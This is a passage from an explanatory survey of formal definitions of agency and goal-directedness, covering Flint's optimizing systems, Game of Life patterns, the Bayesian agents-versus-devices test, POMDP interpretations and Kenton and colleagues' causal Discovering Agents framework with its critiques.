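
A further difficulty comes from classical mechanics, where a set of states of a closed system keeps the same total volume over time, if we count the positions and velocities of all the atoms. So if every state in the basin ends up in the target set, the target set must be at least as large as the basin. When the ball settles at the bottom of the valley, its energy turns into heat, which the atoms can share in a vast number of ways, so the target is small only if we consider the ball and ignore the heat.

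Some goals have no set of target states. Flint notes that a bank balance has no upper limit, so a person earning money moves along a gradient rather than towards a fixed point. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* instead defines a system as optimizing when its state moves up an ordering over time. This definition covers the bank balance, but it brings back the problem of trivial goals, because any system that never repeats a state moves up the ordering that ranks its states by when they occur.

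### Patterns in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar used it to make Flint's ideas precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). They place a pattern *p* in a context *c*, which is the rest of the board, and write the result as *c(p)*. The definition is then:

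*p* is robust for a target set *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the board that starts as *c(p)* eventually reaches a state in *P*.

The basin of attraction is the largest *C* for which this is true. All disturbances have to be on the board from the start, but a moving pattern can be timed to cause one at a chosen later step.

Krakovna and Kumar match several of Flint's examples to patterns. An "eater" can destroy gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, and then recover its own shape. It resembles the ball in the valley, and its target is a board containing only the eater. A glider resembles the satellite because it doesn't return to its course if a collision redirects it. A block, a square of four live cells that never changes, resembles the bottle cap.

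They originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because a few stray cells die out and leave it empty again. Then they realized that every finite pattern passes this test. If we put a single live cell well away from a block, the cell dies at the next step and only the block remains. The definition therefore can't exclude the block without a way to measure the sizes of *C* and *P*. They considered the number of boards in a set, the number of live cells and the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but didn't find a clearly correct measure.

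They also suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict. A pattern that works as a computer is easy to retarget by changing its input, so it isn't robust in contexts that change its input.

### Balls in bowls and creatures in Lenia

Even with a good measure of size, the definition would cover almost any physical system that loses energy to friction. The temperature of a metal bar evens out from nearly any starting distribution, and does so again if someone heats one end. Older accounts of purpose as persistence and plasticity had the same problem. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that if we ascribe agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, the concept no longer distinguishes anything.

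Flint can accept the bar as a weak optimizing system, since the definition is meant to cover more than agents. But this breadth makes the definition less useful for identifying dangerous systems. The reviewer of *The ground of optimization* points out that pandemics and runaway global warming would qualify, though they call for different remedies from AI. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

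*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) narrows the class by defining a goal as an attractor of a system that is far from equilibrium, which roughly means that a flow of energy has to sustain the system. This excludes the ball in the bowl and includes living things. The definition is still too broad, because it also includes a candle flame, which depends on a flow of energy and recovers its shape after a light puff of air.

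This definition may also exclude too much, according to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026). They studied Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life with continuous values, in which some patterns move across the grid while keeping their shape. Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy. They put four of these "creatures" in ten environments with blank regions that gave off no information, starting each one in 360 different directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blank regions, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth usually died on meeting one.

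To see why, Cool and colleagues blanked out a small patch at each point of each creature's body. The patches that caused sharp turns were next to ones that were fatal or destroyed the creature's form, and no creature turned sharply without a long and distorted recovery. They argue that a creature returns to its shape but not its heading, so a disturbance that brings it near the edge of its basin can leave it intact and facing another way. To decide what counted as the same shape, they took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature and accepted anything within the range of variation they showed. They suggest that features of the basin might place balls, creatures and people on one scale of goal-directedness, but leave open whether those features are enough.

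### Which part is the agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. They doubt that retargetability helps. Changing the robot's memory changes where the ball goes, but intervening on almost any other variable in a causal graph also changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

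Flint's requirement that the change be microscopic answers part of the objection, because it rules out reshaping the valley. But if the robot reads its destination from a label on the ground, altering one digit on the label would retarget the whole system, even though the label isn't an agent. Flint could say, as with the liver, that the question needn't have an answer. That reply is less satisfying here, because a developer who wants to make a system safe needs to know which part to change.

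More recent papers differ on whether the boundary between agent and environment can be derived from the system itself. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), the experimenter chooses the boundary, then disturbs either side to measure its effect on the other. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) tries to derive the boundary from how the two sides change together. One of its conditions is that the environment can affect the inside only through the boundary variables. But the choice of boundary is also supposed to serve the system's "operational goals", so using it to define goal-directedness risks circularity.

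## Agents and devices as rival explanations of behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a Bayesian test to ask whether a rule or a goal better predicts what a system does. They call the system a device if we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a function it optimizes. The test assumes that somebody has already picked out a system with inputs and outputs. For that earlier step, Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes picking out patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable.

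The same system can be described as an agent or as a device. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a thrown stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For a network that plays go, the rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning takes a few words to state. Comparing the two descriptions lets us calculate whether ascribing preferences shortens the description of what happens, as Yudkowsky said it should.

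### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try, so the test averages over many of each. Let *D* be the average probability that the rules give to the system's actions, and *G* the average probability that the goals give to them. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent) = *G* / (*D* + *G*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. At each step it moves up, down, left or right. A device's move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it: a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons. That makes 24 contexts and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The average also covers rules that choose at random, with fixed probabilities for each context, and comes to

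*D* = product over all contexts of 3! × *n₁*! × *n₂*! × *n₃*! × *n₄*! / (*n* + 3)!

Here *n* is the number of times the triangle was in the context, and *n₁* to *n₄* are the number of times it made each of the four moves there. The factorials in the numerator make the result larger when the triangle behaves consistently. A context visited four times contributes 1/35 if the triangle makes the same move every time, but only 1/840 if it makes four different moves. The denominator grows with every visit because each move is one more thing to predict, and the 3! makes the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1.

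There are four candidate goals, one for each balloon. For each goal *u*, the observer works out the best moves from every cell. The agent makes one of these with probability 1 − *ε* and some other move with probability *ε*. Averaging over all values of *ε* from 0 to 1 gives

*G_u* = (product of 1/*b* over the best moves made) × (product of 1/(4 − *b*) over the other moves made) × 1/(*T* + 1) × 1/C(*T*, *k*)

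where *b* is the number of equally good best moves at that step, *T* is the number of steps, *k* is the number of steps on which the agent made a best move, and C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. The first two factors divide the probability among moves that the goal doesn't distinguish. The last two are the price of not knowing how error-prone the agent is. Over ten steps they come to 1/11 if every move is a best move, 1/110 if one isn't, and 1/2,772 if five aren't. *G* is the average of *G_u* over the four goals.

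### Trajectories in a gridworld

The table gives the results as negative log likelihoods, −ln *D* and −ln *G*, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The last column gives the odds calculated from the two numbers before it, and a difference of 1 between them changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 300 million to 1 |
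| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |
| Changing goals, if the agent model allows it | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Changing goals, if it doesn't | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, about 1 trillion to 1 |

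The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is better evidence of agency than the direct route because the balloon was hard to reach, and a device with a view of only one cell ahead is unlikely to get there. The direct route was short, and a fairly simple rule could also produce it. If we had initially assumed that agents were a thousand times rarer than devices, the direct route would have left us roughly undecided.

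The test classifies random movement as a "device" with a probability of 92%, but neither explanation is good. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.63, better than both. The test only compares the two explanations, so it always favours one of them unless they tie.

The result for wall-following also depends on which explanations are available. Orseau and colleagues say that describing the triangle as wanting to avoid walls may be tempting, but loses its appeal once we notice the simple rule of turning when there is a wall in front. That may be right, but the experiment didn't compare these two explanations, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. Adding more goals doesn't always help, because some goals predict the same moves. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that heads for some cheese wants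 that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

In the last two rows, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. No single goal explains this well, so the device explanation does much better if the agent must keep the same goal throughout. The agent explanation does better in the other version of the model, which lets the agent change goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Unlimited switching would make any behaviour look purposeful, since each move could be explained by whatever goal it brought closer. The model prevents this by reducing the agent's likelihood with each switch. A switch at step 20 divides it by about 84, so switching improves the explanation only if the new goal then accounts for several moves. The observer still has to decide beforehand how readily an agent may change goals.

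### The interpreter problem

The devices in the gridworld can't plan, but a more general class of devices would include some that can. The most general choice is Solomonoff's universal prior, which can't be computed exactly but covers every computable rule, giving a rule with a description of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^−*ℓ*. One program it covers is an interpreter, which reads a description of a goal and computes the best move. Suppose the interpreter is 1,000 bits long and a certain goal takes 50 bits to write down. An agent with that goal is then also a device of about 1,050 bits, so the agent explanation can't lead by more than about 1,000 bits, however long we watch.

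A lead of 1,000 bits would be convincing, but the length of the interpreter depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command, the interpreter could be just a few bits long, and the test would then hardly ever distinguish agents from devices.

Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior for devices, which also penalizes programs for taking a long time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a version in which a program of *ℓ* bits that runs for *t* steps has a weight of 2^−*ℓ* / *t*. Doubling the running time therefore lowers the weight as much as adding a bit to the program. This penalizes a device for the time it spends planning. For example, if there are four possible moves at each step, an interpreter that plans 20 moves ahead by trying every sequence has about a trillion sequences to go through,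 which lowers its weight as much as adding around 40 bits.

The time penalty still doesn't apply to agents, which causes the opposite problem. Shah's construction can turn any device into an agent whose goal is to do whatever the device would do. Because this agent is not penalised for time, everything may end up looking like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a goal of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^−2*ℓ* instead of 2^−*ℓ*. This hardly affects short goals, but it greatly reduces the weight of goals that spell out a whole policy.

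The correction is rough. Suppose that turning a 20-bit program into a goal adds 5 bits. The goal then has a weight of 2^−50, and the program's own weight falls below that if it runs for more than 2^30 (about a billion) steps. So a short program that runs for long enough still looks like an agent. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior worsens the problem. Filan and colleagues show that it gives a program of length *ℓ* that runs for *t* steps a weight of 2^(−2*ℓ*) / *t*, up to a constant factor, so length already counts double for devices. In the same example, the program would start to look like an agent after roughly a thousand steps.

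### Whether repeated observation helps

Kenton and colleagues interpret the test as defining an agent as a system whose behaviour we can compress by citing an objective, and they make two objections. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has a very short description, and citing a goal can't shorten it much. Second, the test is based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal, as with the rock in the pipe.

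Watching for longer does not always help us choose between the two explanations. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is always on the right, and getting the cheese is the only candidate goal. By the formulas above, if the mouse goes right once, both *D* and *G* are 1/2. If it goes right *n* times in a row, both are 1/(*n* + 1), so the explanations stay tied.

Varying the circumstances does break the tie. If the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and finds it ten times on each side, *G* is 1/21 and *D* is 1/121, because the device has to learn a separate response to each smell. With ten different situations, each occurring ten times, the odds in favour of an agent rise to about 260 million to 1. But by then the mouse is no longer making one simple choice. In the two-smell case there are only four deterministic rules, and two bits are enough to specify which one the mouse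 follows, so a goal can't shorten the description by more than two bits. The first objection therefore holds for very simple systems, but it matters less for the complicated ones that worry alignment researchers.

We can treat the rock the same way by counting "blocks the water" and "doesn't block it" as its two possible moves. As long as the pipe stays the same, the explanations tie, so the test can't settle whether the rock is an agent. Now suppose somebody widens the pipe, so the rock would have to shift to keep blocking it. After ten observations at each width, the rock has made the best move for the supposed goal only half the time. *G* is about 1 in 3.9 million and *D* is 1/121, so the device explanation leads by about 32,000 to 1.

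Answering the second objection therefore requires an experiment on the pipe, not more observation of the same kind. The Bayesian formulas can use the results of such experiments but do not require them. Even with experiments, there would still be disagreement about systems that only react, because a fixed rule that gave the best output in every condition tested would pass. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they think it makes sense to take the intentional stance towards a go network even if it is entirely reactive.

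### Checking a system for consistent beliefs

Another approach is to assume that we know exactly how a system works and ask whether it makes sense to interpret it as an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this for machines with an internal state that changes with each input and determines the output. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden from the decision-maker. The decision-maker gets sensor readings, uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about that state, and picks actions to maximize its expected reward over time.

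To read a machine as solving a POMDP, we assign a belief to each of its internal states. Two conditions must hold:

1. When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is what Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that input.
2. In every state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo give an example of a machine based on a known solution to a POMDP with two hidden states. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that hidden state 1 is the true one. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If the number starts at 0.5, sensor reading 1 raises it to 0.648, while reading 2 lowers it to 0.12. A second reading of 2 lowers it to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1. These updates exactly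 match Bayes' rule.

This definition doesn't require an intentional reading of a system to predict anything better than a mechanical one. The system's beliefs don't have to be true either, since a machine can reason consistently about a world that doesn't exist. But it must update those beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, which excludes anything that only approximates the rule, presumably including people.

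The definition also allows trivial interpretations of systems as agents. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a hidden world whose states copy the machine's own, and a reward for whatever output the machine would give in each state. The machine then always has correct beliefs about this world and acts optimally in it. So a consistent interpretation of a system as an agent isn't enough to make it one.

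### A goal for every deterministic system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a similar result about behaviour alone. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is more than anyone could learn by observation. The theorist invents an environment for the system and an event in it that counts as success. If the system's policy maximizes the probability of at least one success, the theorist may treat the system as having that goal and believing it is in that environment.

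Every system has at least one such reading, because in an environment where success is impossible all policies are equally good. A more demanding condition is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the goal and beliefs determine exactly what it does. The policies that meet this condition for some environment turn out to be exactly the deterministic ones. The proof, in McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, has two halves:

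- A policy that involves chance is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the mixture, so the mixture isn't the only optimal policy.
- For a deterministic policy, we can invent an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible from then on. Suppose that there is a 1/2 chance of success at each step until the first departure. The policy itself is then certain to succeed eventually, while one that departs after ten steps succeeds with a probability of 1,023/1,024.

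McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the Bayesian test. Being optimal for some goal only amounts to being deterministic, and a rock meets that condition as easily as a chess champion does, so optimality is not a special feature of agents' behaviour that a test could detect.

The theorem doesn't refute the test, which compares how well a limited or weighted set of goals predicts behaviour with how well a set of rules does. But it does mean that the result depends entirely on the choice of goals and weights. Preferring simple goals is the natural choice, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that it isn't enough. The paper splits a person's policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Several absurd splits are about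 as simple as any split can be. One has a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy, and another has a reward for doing whatever the policy does. Reversing both a sensible reward and its planner also gives the same behaviour and adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who competently pursues a goal from someone who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong.

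Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy. The observer also has to assume something about how the person plans. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents make the best move apart from random errors, which rules out the reversed planner. But people's errors are often systematic, and someone who reliably took the same wrong turn would look less like an agent than they should.

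On the theorist's reading, a system's best choices can also be a poor guide to its beliefs. Suppose a system succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and enters environment X, and otherwise fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which environment it is in. A second success in X would require action A, while a first success in Y requires action B. Since only the first success matters, the system should always choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from its choices in the usual way would conclude that it was badly misinformed, when it is only ignoring the case in which its action makes no difference. McGregor and colleagues show that a reading can stay consistent over time if the system updates its beliefs as though it hadn't yet succeeded.

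They concede that their framework can't determine which readings are better or more natural, although Dennett's idea depends on the intentional stance being more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer depends on limits to what a system can compute or remember. Such limits do change the theorem. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. No fixed rule works, because the driver would either take the first exit or miss both. The only optimal policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time.

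## Finding agents by whether they adapt to changed consequences

Experiments such as widening the pipe are optional in the Bayesian test, but Kenton and colleagues make them part of the definition. For them, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock isn't one, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

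### The mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which tries to go left or right to find some cheese. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse has to move without knowing where the cheese is.

The causal graph has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, its position afterwards, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which sets how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. Arrows can run from one mechanism to another, which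 lets the graph represent a policy that adapts.

If the mouse ends up where it intended with probability *p*, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*, then

*P*(cheese, if the mouse chooses right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With the original numbers, this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so choosing left wins with probability 0.30. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes one of the mechanisms.

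| Intended side (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Choosing right wins | Choosing left wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Changing 0.9 to 0.1 reverses the better choice, so a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side has the same effect. Changing 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the rule, so an experimenter who tested only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

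The mouse learns about these changes by playing many episodes. The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by making the same change in every episode, which gives the mouse time to learn about it. They intervene on an ordinary variable by changing it in a single episode after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't adapt.

### From experiments to decisions and goals

The procedure for discovering agents starts by finding the arrows in the graph. To check for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, changes the first, and sees whether the second variable's probabilities change. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out discovery. It covers mechanisms as well as ordinary variables, and requires many experiments when there are many of either.

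For the mouse, this reveals edges from the ice and the placement of the cheese to the decision rule. There are no edges in the other direction, because forcing a new rule on the mouse doesn't change how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to be. The edges therefore run from what happens later to what happens earlier. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

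The edges don't yet show what the mouse wants, since its rule responds to the ice as well as the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out some edges as terminal. Suppose there is an edge from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V*. It is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. The mechanism of *V* still responds when the experimenter has cut *W* off from everything it affects. This suggests that *W* matters for its own sake.
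2. The mechanism of *V* stops responding when the experimenter has cut *V* off from everything it affects. This suggests that *V* was responding because of its consequences.

The edge from the cheese passes both tests. The first test has nothing to cut, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, and the mouse still responds. For the second, the experimenter could carry the mouse to the right-hand square whichever way it tries to go. The mouse would then get the cheese equally often with either choice, wherever the cheese is, so it would have no reason to change its rule.

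The edge from the ice fails the first test. The experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to feed the mouse, wherever it ends up. Because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese, the mouse no longer has any reason to care about slipping, and its rule stops responding to the ice.

A second algorithm identifies the agents from the terminal edges. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. The mouse's direction is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is neither.

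Adding mechanisms to a causal graph can change a judgement about safety. One proposal was to reward content recommenders for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. This was meant to remove the incentive to push people towards extreme views, which are easier to predict. An ordinary causal graph seems to confirm that it does. But Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit the model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and so the recommender's policy. The recommender is then adapting to how it influences people's opinions. If the developers obtained the predictions in some other way, this link might be absent, but the ordinary graph would look the same.

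### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system contains agents, the two algorithms correctly identify their decisions and utilities and match them to the right agents. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. Causal paths from each agent's decisions to its utilities connect them all into one group, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Every agent plays optimally in every situation, after any combination of interventions on the mechanisms.
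3. Agents break ties consistently, so they never switch between equally good rules for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof relies on the agent playing optimally. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter give an agent a utility of 1 for one option and 0 for the other, then swap the two utilities. An optimal agent has to switch options, which reveals the edge. If the experimenter then cuts the decision off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good, and a consistent agent keeps the one it has.

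Real animals and people don't always play optimally, and their mistakes can cause the algorithms to give wrong answers. If a mouse keeps adjusting to the ice after its position has stopped affecting whether it gets cheese, the algorithms will label its position a utility. That label is correct if the mouse cares where it ends up, but wrong if it just hasn't noticed the change. Only the assumption of optimal play rules out the second possibility. So even unlimited experiments don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people want from how well they pursue it.

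The fourth assumption, that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, is also strong. The algorithms identify decisions by those edges, so it comes close to assuming that the definition is right. Without the full set of assumptions, Kenton and colleagues guarantee only that the algorithms will find a decision if the graph includes something it is meant to affect, and if the experimenter can make changes that call for a different policy and to which the agent can respond. The algorithms may also mislabel other things as decisions.

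Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, and give two cases in which it fails. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Because the two have the same utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent. In the other case, an agent can affect its own utility only through how somebody else responds to its policy. Suppose police patrols never prevent a burglary in progress, but burglars know how often the patrols catch people afterwards and stay at home if the risk is high. If the police take the burglars' behaviour as given, as the theorem assumes, patrolling gains them nothing, so the algorithm doesn't identify their patrols as a decision.

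### Thermostats, frozen networks and what made them

A thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is too cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

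Kenton and colleagues conclude that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training ends, because the weights stop changing and the policy no longer adapts to changes in what the network's actions do. The training process does count as an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The idea resembles etiological accounts, which explain what something is for by its history of selection or design.

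In a discussion of the paper, co-author Tom Everitt extended the claim to evolution. If people had evolved in another environment, they would have different spinal reflexes, so a reflex gets its agency from evolution, just as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. People qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

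Including the creation process explains why a thermostat seems purposeful and the rock doesn't. It also makes the verdict depend on how much history we include. If a plumber had chosen the rock because it was the right size for the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass the test. Learning that the agent was the training process may not be much help to a developer deciding whether a finished network is safe to release.

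A language model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Agency from a Causal Perspective* that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. If a user tells a model that a command which used to save files now deletes them, the model may stop using the command. The paper treats adaptation as varying in degree and speed. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

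The language model may not have changed its policy. We could say that its policy covers every possible prompt and stayed the same, and that the warning was just another input. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about adaptation in general. A policy that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but fixed if we look at the whole rule. We could also describe the mouse's brain as one unchanging rule that takes the mouse's entire past as input. To decide whether a frozen network adapts, we therefore have to distinguish what belongs to its policy from what is only an input to it.

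### One causal model, two verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues object to this definition. They say that Kenton and colleagues don't explain what makes a variable a mechanism, and that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent in one version but not in the other.

In one example, a mouse observes where the cheese is before moving. We can model the same situation in two ways. If we treat the cheese's position as an ordinary variable, the mouse has a single rule, which is to go towards the cheese, and nothing in the graph shows that rule changing. If we instead treat the position as a mechanism, because it determines whether going right leads to cheese, the mouse adapts its behaviour whenever the cheese moves, and the algorithm identifies it as an agent.

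Whether a thermostat counts as an agent also depends on how we model it. Suppose a thermostat receives a signal that shows whether the unit it controls is set to heat or to cool, and reverses its switching accordingly. This thermostat adapts to a change in what its actions do if we call the setting a mechanism, but follows one fixed rule if we call the setting an input.

Ryan Carey had raised a similar problem in a comment on the post introducing Kenton and colleagues' paper. He argued that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables, but that physical systems don't come with that division. He concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

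Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Ordinary variables take a new value in each round, and mechanisms determine those values. An appendix to the paper illustrates this with an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between several options and gets a reward each time. Its choice and reward in the first round affect the rule it uses to choose in the second. If we leave that first choice and reward out of the graph, a direct edge runs from the way rewards are determined to the rule for choosing. We then merge each first-round mechanism with the same mechanism in the second round.

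This reply does settle the case of the mouse that sees the cheese. If the cheese's position varies between rounds, it is an ordinary variable, and going towards the cheese is the mouse's rule. To test whether the mouse is an agent, we have to make a lasting change, such as installing a mirror that always makes the cheese appear on the wrong side. A mouse that learns will start going away from the cheese it sees, but a toy built to follow cheese won't. An experiment can therefore answer what had been a question about labels, and its answer seems right.

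Someone still has to decide how long a round lasts and which rounds belong to the same series. A thermostat's rule doesn't change over a single winter, but it does change over decades of product development, because designers respond to changes in heaters. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent in the repeated game therefore depends on the timescale. Choosing a timescale is better than applying arbitrary labels, because people can state the timescale and agree on it.

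In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov points out a more serious difficulty. The repeated game assumes that policies stay the same within a round, but people can change theirs in response to a single event. Someone who reads a notice that the cheese has moved will change plans immediately, and others who expect this will take it into account. Shortening the rounds helps with agents that learn slowly, but no round is short enough for agents that might change their minds at any moment, and those agents matter most for safety.

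Leventov also argues that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it shows up only through its ordinary variable, the person drawing the graph has imagined it. Everitt answered that the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes informal arguments about agency more precise. This reply is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it gives less support to the claim that the algorithms can discover agents from data.

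### Leaving variables out

The labels depend on which variables are in the graph, as Kenton and colleagues show with a thermometer. Their graph contains a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If we leave out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out only the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is its utility.

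Abel and colleagues go further, claiming that one reasonable choice of variables can reveal an agent where another shows none. Kenton and colleagues' example doesn't establish this, because all three graphs contain an agent. We can easily construct a graph that shows no agent by leaving out the cheese and everything else the mouse affects. But that graph would lack the evidence needed to tell whether the mouse is an agent, so it wouldn't show that the mouse isn't one. *Discovering Agents* lists including the right variables as a condition for finding a decision.

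*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to approaches that model agents from the outside, including the causal definition, and instead looks for a mechanism within the system that initiates its actions. The causal definition does omit such a mechanism, since it classifies two systems that adapt in the same way identically, whatever happens inside them.

### When several agents act as one

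*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is the most substantial follow-up to *Discovering Agents*. It defines utilities as functions of the ordinary variables in the graph instead of as separate variables. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, separate variables for their utilities would be related by logic and not by cause and effect. In this account, a mechanism is an agent with a given utility function if its response is rational for that function whatever the other mechanisms are.

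This lets trivial goals back in, because any response is rational for something that values all outcomes equally. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour also changes between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. That excludes the rock but not everything we would want to exclude. If moving the cheese happened to make the floor more slippery, the ice would count as a non-trivial agent, because it would respond to a change in another mechanism and its response would be rational for a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues' second test excludes the ice, because the ice would go on responding even if the mouse's position had no effect on anything.

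The new framework solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues left open about actor-critic systems, which are reinforcement learners with two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The algorithms label the two parts as separate agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to score well with the critic. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

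Suppose the critic correctly predicts rewards of 3 and 5 for two actions, so the actor chooses the second. If the reward for the first action rises to 6, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches. If we held the predictions fixed, the actor would still choose the second action, so only the actor and critic together adapt to changes in the reward.

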